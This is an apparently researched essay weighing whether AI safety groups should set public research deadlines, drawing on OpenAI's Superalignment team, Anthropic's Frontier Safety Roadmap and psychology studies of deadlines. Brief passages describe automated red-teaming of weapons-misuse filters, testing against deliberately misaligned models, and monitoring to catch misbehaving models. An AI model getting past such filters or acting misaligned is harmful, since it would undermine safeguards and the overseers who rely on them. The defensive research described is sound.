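# Whether AI safety organizations should announce public research deadlines

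## What a public research deadline is and who has set one

A public research deadline is a published statement that an organization will reach a specific research result by a specific date. The best-known example in AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, dates from July 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced several more since, while independent nonprofits mostly set no public dates. People in the field disagree about whether organizations should set these deadlines. A date may speed up important work, but it may also lead to promises that nobody can keep.

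An AI safety organization is any group that does research to make AI systems safe, whether a team inside a company or an independent nonprofit. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models, and they have their own safety teams.

Their announcements often concern two research areas, alignment and interpretability. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the main difficulty is that current methods depend on human supervision, and people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. Interpretability research explains a model's behavior by examining its internal workings. That behavior emerges from training rather than being written by hand, and in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025),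 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what researchers see inside a model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers." Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team aims in the long term to break a model into understandable components and describe how they interact, though over the past year the team has turned toward work that could benefit safety sooner.

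### The four parts of a deadline

A complete deadline specifies the result, the date, who will judge whether the organization reached the result, and what happens if it did not.

In an invented example, a nonprofit announces in January that by June 30 of the following year it will release a program that detects hidden sabotage instructions in AI models. A university group will plant such instructions in 50 models, mix these with 50 clean ones, and run the program on all 100. The program passes if it catches at least 45 of the 50 and raises no more than five false alarms. The group will publish the score, whatever it is. If the program fails the test or is not ready by June 30, the nonprofit will return the unspent part of its grant and publish an account of what went wrong.

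Without the figure of 45, almost any program would pass. Replacing June 30 with "next year" would give the nonprofit six more months. Without the university, the organization that set the goal would also decide whether it had met it, which is known as self-grading. Without the refund and the written account, the organization could miss the goal without acknowledging it.

Announcements rarely have all four parts. OpenAI's 2023 announcement named a result, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" (superintelligence being AI far smarter than any person), and a date four years away. Jan Leike, who co-led the new Superalignment team, put the date at mid-2027 in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The announcement also had a judge of sorts, because OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning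 and safety community that it has been solved. But that community has no procedure for deciding this, and OpenAI set no consequence for failure, saying only that it hoped its findings would help others plan.

Anthropic's best-known date is even less precise. Amodei wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. "Most" is hard to judge without a list of the problems, and "by 2027" could mean the first day of that year or the last.

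A much more precise example comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals that the company has kept public since February 2026. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders to look for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The goal, as recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to have by January 1, 2027 an in-house method that found at least as much as all of those outsiders combined. Anyone given both sets of findings could try to compare them, but Anthropic would decide whether it had met the goal.

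### Statements that resemble a deadline

A forecast also pairs a result with a date, so people often confuse forecasts with deadlines. A forecaster states what will probably happen, whoever brings it about, while an organization that sets a deadline states what it intends to achieve itself. An organization that misses its deadline fell short or chose to do something else, whereas a failed forecast means the forecaster misjudged the world.

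Amodei gave both a forecast and a goal in one April 2025 essay. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. His 2027 goal is plainly earlier than that forecast, though the two results are worded somewhat differently, so the dates do not flatly contradict each other. He probably chose the earlier date because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027 and wanted the tools ready for it. A need-based date like this is set by when a result will be needed rather than by how long the work should take.

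Sometimes it is unclear whether an announced date is a goal or a prediction. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was aiming for an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, introduced the first of these in a livestream with the words "we think it is plausible," according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A reporter for The Information described a "very specific prediction," while OpenAI calls the dates goals. This ambiguity matters because it lets a company claim an achievement if it meets the date and say it only guessed wrong if it doesn't.

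A resource pledge is a promise of staff, money or computing power for research. An organization can honor it in full and still fail to get the result. The Superalignment announcement contained both a four-year deadline and a pledge of 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured up to that point. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work later told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that computing power. The deadline was still three years away, so they were describing a broken pledge rather than a missed deadline.

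Promises to produce a document are easy to mistake for research deadlines because AI companies list them side by side. Anthropic has a policy proposal on independent evaluators due on December 15, 2026, and a policy framework on the pace of AI development due on January 15, 2027. The company can meet the second deadline by publishing an explanation of why it decided not to make a proposal. A company that decides to write a document can usually do so, but it can't guarantee that an experiment will work. Anthropic's confidence ratings in its archive of past goals reflect this difference. The company was "highly confident" of finishing an internal report on data retention by April 1, 2026, and finished it on March 29. It had only "moderate confidence" in its search for holes in its weapons filters, explaining that "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict."

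The last commitment that resembles a research deadline is the capability trigger, which has no calendar date. An organization promises to have some protection in place before its models can do some dangerous thing, whenever that turns out to be. Anthropic built the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, on this principle. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) summarizes the original promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

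A trigger ties the protection to the danger, whereas a calendar date may fall too late or needlessly early. But someone has to declare that the models have reached the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that they had not, though he does not think the company actually made unreasonable calls (Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). A deadline would probably create the opposite temptation, to declare that the result had been reached.

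Calendar deadlines and deadlines tied to AI capabilities can work together. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its dated goals by then. But if the capability arrives early, the calendar dates do not move up automatically.

### Goals and commitments

Nearly all of these deadlines are public goals, meaning published targets that the organization says it may miss or change, rather than commitments, which are published promises that the organization says it is bound to keep. Altman made clear that he was offering a goal when he said of the research intern and its successor, "We may totally fail at this goal," as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI had likewise said that Superalignment was "not guaranteed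 to succeed."

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explicitly classes the Roadmap items as "public goals" and not as "hard commitments." Anthropic promises to grade its own progress on them publicly. It may revise the goals, but says it will try not to water them down merely because it cannot deliver. It makes firmer promises about reporting: it will publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months, and discuss in each one any Roadmap goals that it changed or missed.

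In practice, a commitment is firmer than a goal, but by less than the word suggests. Anthropic wrote the policy, and its board can approve a new version. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise to pause. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund thought an escape clause had made the promise conditional from the start, but they still report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments when the company dropped it. Breaking a commitment does more harm to a company than missing a goal, but in both cases the harm is mostly embarrassment. If Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, Karnofsky expects the company to be embarrassed, its leaders to be annoyed and the staff involved to get worse performance reviews.

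### The main cases

The table lists research results that OpenAI and Anthropic have set public dates for. It includes only those that have drawn the most discussion or already have an outcome, and it leaves out promises to produce documents.

| Who | Result | Announced | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Superalignment) | Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | Mid-2027 | Date still ahead; OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
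| Anthropic | Interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems | April 2025 | "By 2027" | No verdict yet; Lindsey reports a shift to nearer-term safety work |
| OpenAI | Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI declared the goal reached on September 6, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open |
| Anthropic (Roadmap) | In-house search for holes in its weapons filters that at least matches its bug bounty | February 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Anthropic declared it complete in October 2026 |
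| Anthropic (Roadmap) | Inventory and cost analysis for an extremely secure research environment | April 2026 | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | Anthropic moved the date once, then declared the substance "broadly achieved" |
| Anthropic (Roadmap) | Systematic checks of its model Claude against the company's written principles for it | February 2026 | October 1, 2026 | Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026, with parts of it done |

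The two automated-researcher goals are borderline entries on the list, since a machine that does AI research can make AI more powerful as easily as it can make AI safer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defends the project partly on safety grounds, because an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

### What people hope for and what they fear

Those who favor public dates claim three benefits:

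- **Faster work.** A public date can act as a forcing function, an arrangement that makes an organization do work it would otherwise put off.
- **Talent and resources.** A bold target with a date on it may attract researchers who would have worked on something else, and help a safety team win money and computing power.
- **Accountability.** Outsiders who know what an organization promised, and for when, can ask on the day whether it delivered.

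Against these stand four harms:

- **Overpromising.** Nobody knows how long an unsolved research problem will take, so an organization that names a date may be claiming knowledge it does not have.
- **Work chosen for show.** Researchers facing a date may pursue a proxy, something visible and measurable that stands in for the result they actually want.
- **Safety-washing.** A company may gain a reputation for safety from the announcement alone, having done little to make AI safer.
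- **Lost credibility.** Each missed date may make people less willing to believe the organization's next promise, or the warnings of safety researchers in general.

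## Whether announced dates get safety work done sooner

Nobody has tested this directly by giving some AI safety teams a public deadline and comparing them with similar teams that don't have one. Psychologists have tested deadlines, ambitious goals and public announcements on other people, mostly students. There is also one detailed real-world record, Anthropic's public log of what happened to the dated goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

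### Experiments on deadlines, goals and announcements

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported the best-known deadline experiments in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In the first, 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT each had to write three short papers. One class of 48 had fixed deadlines spaced evenly through the term. Near the start of the term, the 51 people in the other class chose their own deadline for each paper, and they lost 1% of the grade for each day they were late. Early papers earned no extra credit, so the safe choice was the last day of class for all three. Only about a quarter of the class chose that, and the rest picked earlier dates, apparently because they expected to procrastinate without them. Even so, the class with fixed deadlines averaged higher grades, about 89 against 86.

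In a second experiment, Ariely and Wertenbroch paid 60 students to proofread three texts, each with 100 errors. Students earned 10 cents for every error they caught and lost a dollar for every day they were late. One group had to hand in a text every week, another had a single deadline after three weeks, and the last group set its own dates. Students with weekly deadlines caught nearly twice as many errors as those with a single deadline, and students who set their own dates came in between. Much of the gap between the self-set and weekly groups came from students who picked bad dates. Those who spaced their own deadlines evenly did about as well as the weekly group.

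*Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2020), by Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman, also found that many students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines did not appear to make them more likely to finish.

A deadline is also a kind of goal, and research on goals is far more extensive. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of it in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), covering more than 100 tasks and 40,000 people. People with specific, difficult goals did better than people trying to do their best, typically by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. A gain of half a standard deviation would lift an average performer above about 69% of those without such a goal.

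In one early study, *The "Practical Significance" of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting* (1975), Latham and J. James Baldes worked with logging-truck drivers. When told to do their best, the drivers loaded their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. Latham and Baldes then gave them a target of 94%, with no extra pay, and within months loads reached around 90%.

Those drivers already knew how to load a truck, so more effort meant more logs. Goals help less when the task is complex. Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke combined earlier studies in *Task Complexity as a Moderator of Goal Effects* (1987) and found that goals improved performance by roughly 0.7 standard deviations on the simplest tasks but only 0.4 to 0.5 on the most complex. The complex tasks included scientific and engineering work and the research output of university faculty.

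Setting a goal can worsen performance on an unfamiliar task. In *Motivation and Cognitive Abilities* (1989), Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman studied US Air Force trainees learning a simulated air traffic control job. Trainees performed worse when given a target score at the start, probably because worrying about the score used up attention they needed for learning. The same kind of target helped once they understood the task. For new and complex work, Locke and Latham therefore recommend learning goals, in which people aim to discover a certain number of ways to do the task rather than reach a level of performance.

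Four experiments by Peter Gollwitzer, Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, reported in *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), suggest that telling other people about a goal can make someone work less toward it. In the laboratory, law students wrote down that they intended to make the most of their legal education. An experimenter read what some of them had written and ignored what the others had written. All of them then had up to 45 minutes to work on legal cases and could stop whenever they liked. Students whose intentions the experimenter had read did less work, but only if they were strongly committed to becoming lawyers. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's explanation is that recognition gave these students a premature sense of already being lawyers.

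*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (2016), a much larger study by Benjamin Harkin, Thomas Webb, Betty Chang and colleagues, including Sheeran, combined 138 experiments with almost 20,000 people. Prompting people to track their progress made them more likely to reach their goals, and the effect was larger when they reported the results or made them public. These findings differ from Gollwitzer's but are compatible with them, since his students had announced only an intention, whereas the people in Harkin's studies reported what they had done. If the same holds for organizations, an announcement alone may do little good or even some harm, and most of the benefit would come from the progress reports that follow it.

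### How far the experiments apply to research teams

The proofreaders already knew how to proofread, and the students' main difficulty was making themselves do the work. A research team may be working as hard as it can and still be stuck because nobody knows which approach will succeed. A deadline would put more pressure on that team without helping it find an approach, and the results from the air traffic trainees suggest that the pressure could slow the team down.

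Ariely and Wertenbroch also took marks or money from students who were late, while an AI company that misses a public goal pays no fine and can usually move the date. Companies also choose their own deadlines, which worked less well than deadlines set by others in both experiments.

Gollwitzer's result is probably the hardest to apply to organizations, because it concerns how individuals feel about their own identity over periods of 45 minutes to a week. Researchers at a company that has just announced a grand safety goal may also feel that they have already achieved something, but nobody has tested this. Unlike the law students, these researchers can't leave after half an hour.

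Wood, Mento and Locke found that specific, hard goals help with complex work, though less than with simple work. This is the finding most likely to carry over to AI safety, because their evidence includes professional researchers, and it is a reason to expect a modest benefit from research deadlines. But psychologists can count a professor's publications much more easily than they can tell whether the professor discovered anything important, so the benefit could be even smaller for the kind of result that AI safety needs.

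### The forcing-function argument

Anthropic's argument for public dates is about coordination and doesn't depend on anybody procrastinating. The Roadmap explains that many of Anthropic's safety goals need people from different departments, with different managers, to work together. Publishing the goals is supposed to act as a "forcing function" for this coordination. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is more candid about the obstacle, saying that the work sometimes requires sacrifices from other parts of the company and can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

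The filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons illustrate the problem. Researchers can invent a good filter, but engineers then have to build it into every product and keep it fast and cheap. Other staff have to deal with customers whose legitimate questions are blocked, and with the partner companies that sell access to the models. All of these people may agree that the filter matters and still have something more urgent to do this week. A public goal gives whoever is pressing them to finish a better argument, since the company has publicly said it will get this done.

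Anthropic's evidence that this works comes from its own history. It believes its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy was effective in pushing it to develop the protections it switched on in May 2025, including these filters. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a very similar policy. He is an insider defending his own project, though he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

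That success came under a harsher arrangement, however. In 2025 Anthropic had a capability trigger backed by a promise to pause, instead of a calendar date, and the Roadmap contains no such threat. Karnofsky argues that the threat mattered less than people think. He attributes most of the pressure to everyone at the company knowing that the goal was public and that the leadership supported it, so that anyone who got in the way would meet resistance. If he is right, dated goals should keep most of the old policy's force. They may even gain some, because he thinks the old requirements for more advanced models were so far out of reach that they distorted the company's work, whereas Anthropic chose the Roadmap's goals to be ambitious but achievable. He accepts that this is an open question.

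His account also raises a doubt about whether the goals need to be public. All of Anthropic's full-time employees can read an unredacted version of the Roadmap. If pressure from colleagues is the main reason people meet the goals, an internal memo with the same dates might work nearly as well. Publishing the goals means the company could be embarrassed in front of outsiders if it misses them, and makes it harder for the leadership to drop a goal quietly. Those are advantages, but nobody has measured how much they add to the effect of an internal deadline.

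### What became of the Roadmap's goals

Anthropic set the first goals on February 19, 2026, and for some it stated how confident it was of success. The table lists those it had closed by the end of October. The information comes from the Roadmap's change log and from Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive that preserves the original wording.

| Goal | Original date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
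|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished March 29 |
| Choose and start one to three security "moonshots" | April 1, 2026 | High | Two projects under way by April 2 |
| Inventory and cost analysis for an extremely secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | None given | Date moved to September 30; "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None given | Prototype built |
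| Policy roadmap for governments | July 1, 2026 | None given | Framework published in June |
| In-house red-teaming that matches the bug bounty | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Finished October 6, 2026 |
| Systematic checks of Claude's alignment | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired October 19, partly done |

**Data retention.** Anthropic promises some customers that it will not store their conversations, which protects confidential information but makes misuse harder to detect. Its goal was to write a report on how to handle this conflict and then, within six weeks, either set a new dated goal or announce that it would not set one. Anthropic finished the report three days early. On May 5, six days before the second deadline, it announced that it would not set a new goal. It was starting a major project on data retention for certain future models, and thought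 that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions."

This remark fits the forcing-function argument well. If dates help with work that nobody would otherwise get around to, they are unnecessary for work that already has momentum. The remark also implies that Anthropic does not believe public dates speed up all work. But Anthropic said it would publish something about its thinking on data retention without saying when, so outsiders cannot say that the project is late.

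**Security moonshots** are ambitious projects to protect Anthropic's models from the world's best-resourced attackers. In February, Anthropic listed seven candidates and promised only to choose one to three projects and begin work. By April 2 it had chosen two. One was a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical protections, to find out how much such measures would slow researchers down. The other, which was not among the seven, was a way to prove that an output came from a particular model and not from one an intruder had altered.

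The mock-up's first phase was an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. This is close to what Locke and Latham call a learning goal, because Anthropic promised to find out what the work would involve before promising to do it. Ten days before the May 15 deadline, the company moved it to September 30. It wanted the same people to work on another Roadmap goal, a long list of ordinary security improvements, because it thought that would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two.

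In October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components." It had made the inventory and gone further, building prototype environments and running real work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not focused on the physical security controls, "in favor of other work." The project's description included those controls, though arguably not in the first phase, so whether the company met the goal depends on how strictly one reads it. Anthropic now plans to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future, a striking change from its skepticism in May. The published goal may have kept the company from abandoning the project. If it did, this is the best example in the record of a public date working as its supporters hope, but Anthropic has not said that it did.

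The verification project went more smoothly. The prototype runs on Anthropic's live systems, and the company now signs all the text that passes between its models and its internal systems. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic also renamed the project from "provable inference" to the broader "inference verification" because it had concluded that it did not need a strict proof.

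Anthropic had promised to share ambitious policy proposals by July 1, with requirements that grow stricter as AI becomes more dangerous. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reported on June 10, three weeks before the deadline, that the company had published two frameworks, one of which called for governments to have authority to block risky models. On July 8 Anthropic declared the goal complete and said it would set a new one, which it did in October.

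Anthropic's goal for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, was to match its bug bounty with an automated system. It compared the system with the best human submission on eight questions with each of three generations of filters, and the system did at least as well in all 24 cases. This is the clearest success among the research goals, and it came almost three months early.

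The alignment goal had the least clear-cut outcome. Anthropic publishes a document called Claude's Constitution, which describes how it wants its model Claude to behave, and the goal was to check more systematically that Claude's training and behavior matched it. One requirement was to update the public Constitution within 90 days of any relevant internal change. In July Anthropic changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. The company called this a clarification, although the 90 days now start later.

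October 1 passed without an announcement. On October 19 Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" and reported its progress. It had kept the public Constitution up to date and was assessing its models against it. It had also started a process for checking a sample of Claude's training data, but stopped running it routinely because it caught nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had tested its alignment arguments against deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than intended.

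Dropping a check that never finds anything may be good management, unless the check finds nothing because it is bad at detecting violations. Anthropic could test for this by planting a few violations in the data and seeing whether the process caught them, but it did not report doing so.

The company's stated confidence did not predict these results well. It had only moderate confidence in the parts that used interpretability, yet all of its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include interpretability evidence. It had high confidence in the rest of its alignment assessments, which appears to include the testing that fell short. However, including interpretability evidence in a system card is an easier standard to meet than the original one, which was that interpretability should reveal something meaningful that behavioral tests alone do not.

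Since then, the Roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment, the area where research is least predictable. Anthropic says it is still considering which goals would be most effective, and for now promises only to keep the public Constitution up to date. The Roadmap still includes a goal to monitor all important AI development inside the company by January 1, 2027, which would help catch misbehaving models.

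### Whether "goals" bind anybody

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, doubted from the start that such goals would mean much. In his review of the new policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he expected the Roadmap to influence Anthropic somewhat but saw nothing in the policy likely to constrain the company in an important way. He pointed out that Anthropic distinguishes goals from commitments but can revise both. He has no objection to combining firm promises with aspirations, but in his view this policy contains only soft promises and aspirations, so outsiders have to trust the company. He would take the word "commitment" seriously if Anthropic clearly identified promises it could change only through a slower, well-defined procedure.

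Anthropic's closest thing to an answer is its pledge to try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot meet them. That pledge was already in the policy Mowshowitz was reviewing, and he noted it but was not reassured.

The record since then gives some support to both sides. Anthropic has announced every change it made and explained most of them, which is more than a company would do if it did not take its goals seriously. It has also never said that it weakened a goal because it could not deliver. It delayed the moonshot inventory because other security work mattered more, and set the physical controls aside for a similar reason. It stopped the routine checks of training data because they found nothing new. It said it had tested its alignment arguments less than it intended but gave no reason, and this case comes closest to breaking the pledge.

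The pledge is almost impossible to break visibly, because a company with limited staff can nearly always describe a failure to finish as a decision to do something else, and often the description will be true. When Anthropic moved people from the mock-up to ordinary security improvements, it was both unable to do everything on time and making a sensible choice about priorities. Outsiders cannot tell how much of each was involved, and people inside the company might not agree either. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the pledge does not strictly bind Anthropic, but it does require the company to give a public reason whenever it changes course, which is a weaker but still useful constraint.

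### The goals still open, and a delay outside the Roadmap

Five goals remained open after October, and four of them fall due between December 15, 2026 and January 15, 2027. The earliest is a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who should pay them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. There was no sign of the proposal by early December, but it was not yet due. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It covers Anthropic's own arrangements and does not explain what governments should do.

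Meanwhile, Anthropic made a much bigger safety decision without any apparent reference to the Roadmap. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company was voluntarily delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. The paragraph announcing the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), does not mention the Roadmap or any of its goals. Neither do the news reports *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

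The delay resembles the old promise to pause more than a dated goal. Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to ABC News, so unfinished safety work holds up the company's main product. To speed up that work, Anthropic's leaders also reassigned staff on a scale that nothing in the Roadmap's log matches. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

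### What the record can and cannot show

As the table shows, Anthropic finished most of what it promised, much of it on time. But the company chose goals that it expected to reach. According to Karnofsky, it asked the people whose help each goal would need whether they thought the goal was doable. The high completion rate mostly shows that those people judged well, and it would be much the same if the dates hadn't changed anyone's pace.

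Completion times are better evidence, because people working to a deadline tend to finish just before it. Anthropic finished the data-retention report three days early and announced its decision about a follow-up goal six days early. It chose its moonshots within about a day of the deadline, and it gives September 30, the due date, as the day it completed their first phase. This pattern suggests that the dates influenced when people finished. It does not show that they finished sooner than they otherwise would have, since people also let work expand to fill the time they have, and a team that predicts its progress well will finish near the predicted date without any pressure.

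Most of these cases were also reports, choices or inventories. The most successful research goal, automated red-teaming, was finished so far ahead of schedule that the date can hardly have driven the work at the end. Improvements in AI explain the early finish at least as well. ABC News cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and finding ways past a filter is a fairly well-specified task. Each better model gives some help to a team building an automated attacker, whether or not the team has a deadline.

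Work with a public date can also displace other work. Anthropic delayed its moonshot inventory to speed up a different Roadmap goal, and that tradeoff was visible because both goals were on the Roadmap. If a public date pulls people away from safety work that has no date, the log will show the success but not the loss. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile when the dated work is more important, but even proof that a goal was met early would not show that safety work as a whole had sped up.

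Judging by the Roadmap so far, public dates probably help a large company make decisions, finish documents and get departments to cooperate. There is very little evidence that they speed up uncertain research. The goals due in January will not add much evidence, because Anthropic has just moved so many people into safety work that the extra staff could easily be the reason for an early finish.

Better evidence would take little effort to collect. Before publishing a goal, Anthropic could ask the team when it would expect to finish without a public date, keep the answer sealed, and release it along with the outcome. A team that knows a deadline is coming might pad its estimate, but after a dozen goals, outsiders could at least see whether teams with public dates regularly finished earlier than they had estimated.

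## Whether deadlines attract researchers and computing power

Supporters of public deadlines hope that setting a date for an ambitious goal will attract more researchers and computing power. These might speed up even a team that is already working as hard as it can.

A machine learning engineer might think AI safety matters and plan to work on it eventually. A general promise to make AI safe gives her no reason to change jobs this year. But if a company announces that it intends to solve a central problem within four years, she can see that she would miss most of the work if she waited. She may also conclude that the company's leaders are serious, since they have risked looking foolish.

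A public deadline gives safety researchers at an AI company an argument in budget meetings, where they compete for expensive chips that could also train the next product. A team with a deadline can work out how many chips it will need and when. Executives who refuse the request then have to accept that they are putting a public promise at risk. Outside the company, the deadline gives journalists something to report and donors a reason to give now.

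A public deadline is not guaranteed to attract researchers or computing power. An organization can easily announce a date that is years away, and its executives may think they can deny researchers chips this quarter and catch up later.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best test of the argument. The company announced a deadline, a pledge of computing power and a call for recruits on the same day, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

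### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI introduced the team on July 5, 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to work out how to align superintelligence.

The plan needed a great deal of computing power. Once the automated researcher existed, OpenAI could expand its research staff by running more copies on more chips. Leike thought the human team would probably never exceed 100 people. He told Filan that the strategy was to "turn compute into alignment" ("compute" means computing power), and that this was why OpenAI had pledged 20% of what it had secured. So the pledge came mainly from the research strategy, and a team with the same strategy but no deadline would also have needed the chips.

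OpenAI aimed its call for recruits at people from outside the field. It told successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" This matters for the argument, because a researcher who leaves one safety group for another adds nobody to the field, while a newcomer does. (Amodei's 2025 essay on interpretability also combined a date with an appeal for more researchers.)

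Leike used the deadline in his recruiting. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he listed the reasons to apply: the problem was important, the team was talented and had a lot of resources, and OpenAI was at the forefront of the technology. He also said that the team had set a goal of solving the problem in four years and was "serious about that."

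### Why Leike chose four years

Leike gave Filan two reasons for the date. He wanted a goal that was very ambitious but felt achievable, and a result early enough to be useful even if AI advanced very quickly. When Wiblin asked whether he expected AI to reach human level in about four years, Leike said nobody knew how much time there was and called the date "kind of a middle ground." The date was therefore based partly on when the result would be needed and partly on a guess about how fast the research could go.

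He had also set interim goals by working backward from mid-2027. By mid-2025, the team should have found techniques that would make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. By mid-2026, the automated researcher should be mostly finished, leaving a year to use it on the problem of superintelligence.

This schedule depended on how fast AI improved. The team had tried using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to help much. If later models were no better, the project would take longer, but the danger would also be further off. If AI improved faster than expected, the team would have to change its plan.

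Filan asked what would happen if AI advanced on schedule but the team missed its deadline. "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal," Leike said, adding that the team was accountable for it. He said the next step would depend on the state of the world, and that OpenAI might look for ways to gain more time or decide its approach had been wrong. Leike admitted this was "a pretty high-level answer," but he thought even a failure would teach people something about how hard alignment is.

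The milestones for 2025 and 2026 might have helped the team win resources, because people could have asked about them well before 2027. But Leike mentioned them only in the interview and didn't tie any amount of computing power to them. OpenAI's announcement contained only the final date.

### Who joined and what the team produced

The announcement drew attention. Wiblin told his listeners that it had "generated a lot of buzz," which he attributed to both the huge amount of computing power and the four-year goal. The South China Morning Post chose the computing power for its headline.

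Its effect on hiring was less impressive. The team had about 20 people that summer, but they came from inside OpenAI. Leike posted that most of the company's previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He told Wiblin that he expected to hire at least ten more people by the end of the year, and that most of the people the team was recruiting had never worked on alignment.

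About 25 people remained on the team when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, according to Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The team had therefore grown by only about five people in ten months, though it may have hired more, since some had left. There appear to be no public figures on how many people applied, how many came from other fields, or how many cared about the deadline.

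OpenAI also used the project to bring money and newcomers to alignment research outside the company. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing power and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

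The whole sum would have paid for five of the largest grants or about 66 fellowships, which is a lot for a small field. But the deadline probably had little to do with it. The grants announcement did not mention the four-year goal, and it conveyed urgency by suggesting that superintelligence could arrive within ten years.

The team's best-known research was on weak-to-strong generalization, which uses today's models to study how people might supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model stands in for the people, and a large model for the smarter system. In the version Leike described to Filan, researchers take a set of problems and label the ones the small model gets right as easy. They then look for ways to make the large model do well on the whole set, including hard problems that nobody has supervised it on. If such methods work, people could supervise an AI system on tasks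 they understand and have some confidence in how it handles the rest.

The deadline probably didn't inspire the research in the team's December 2023 paper, which Kahn describes as a successful attempt to have a weaker model control a stronger one. When Leike spoke to Filan soon after the July announcement, OpenAI already had a group working on generalization, led by the researcher Collin Burns.

### What the 20% meant

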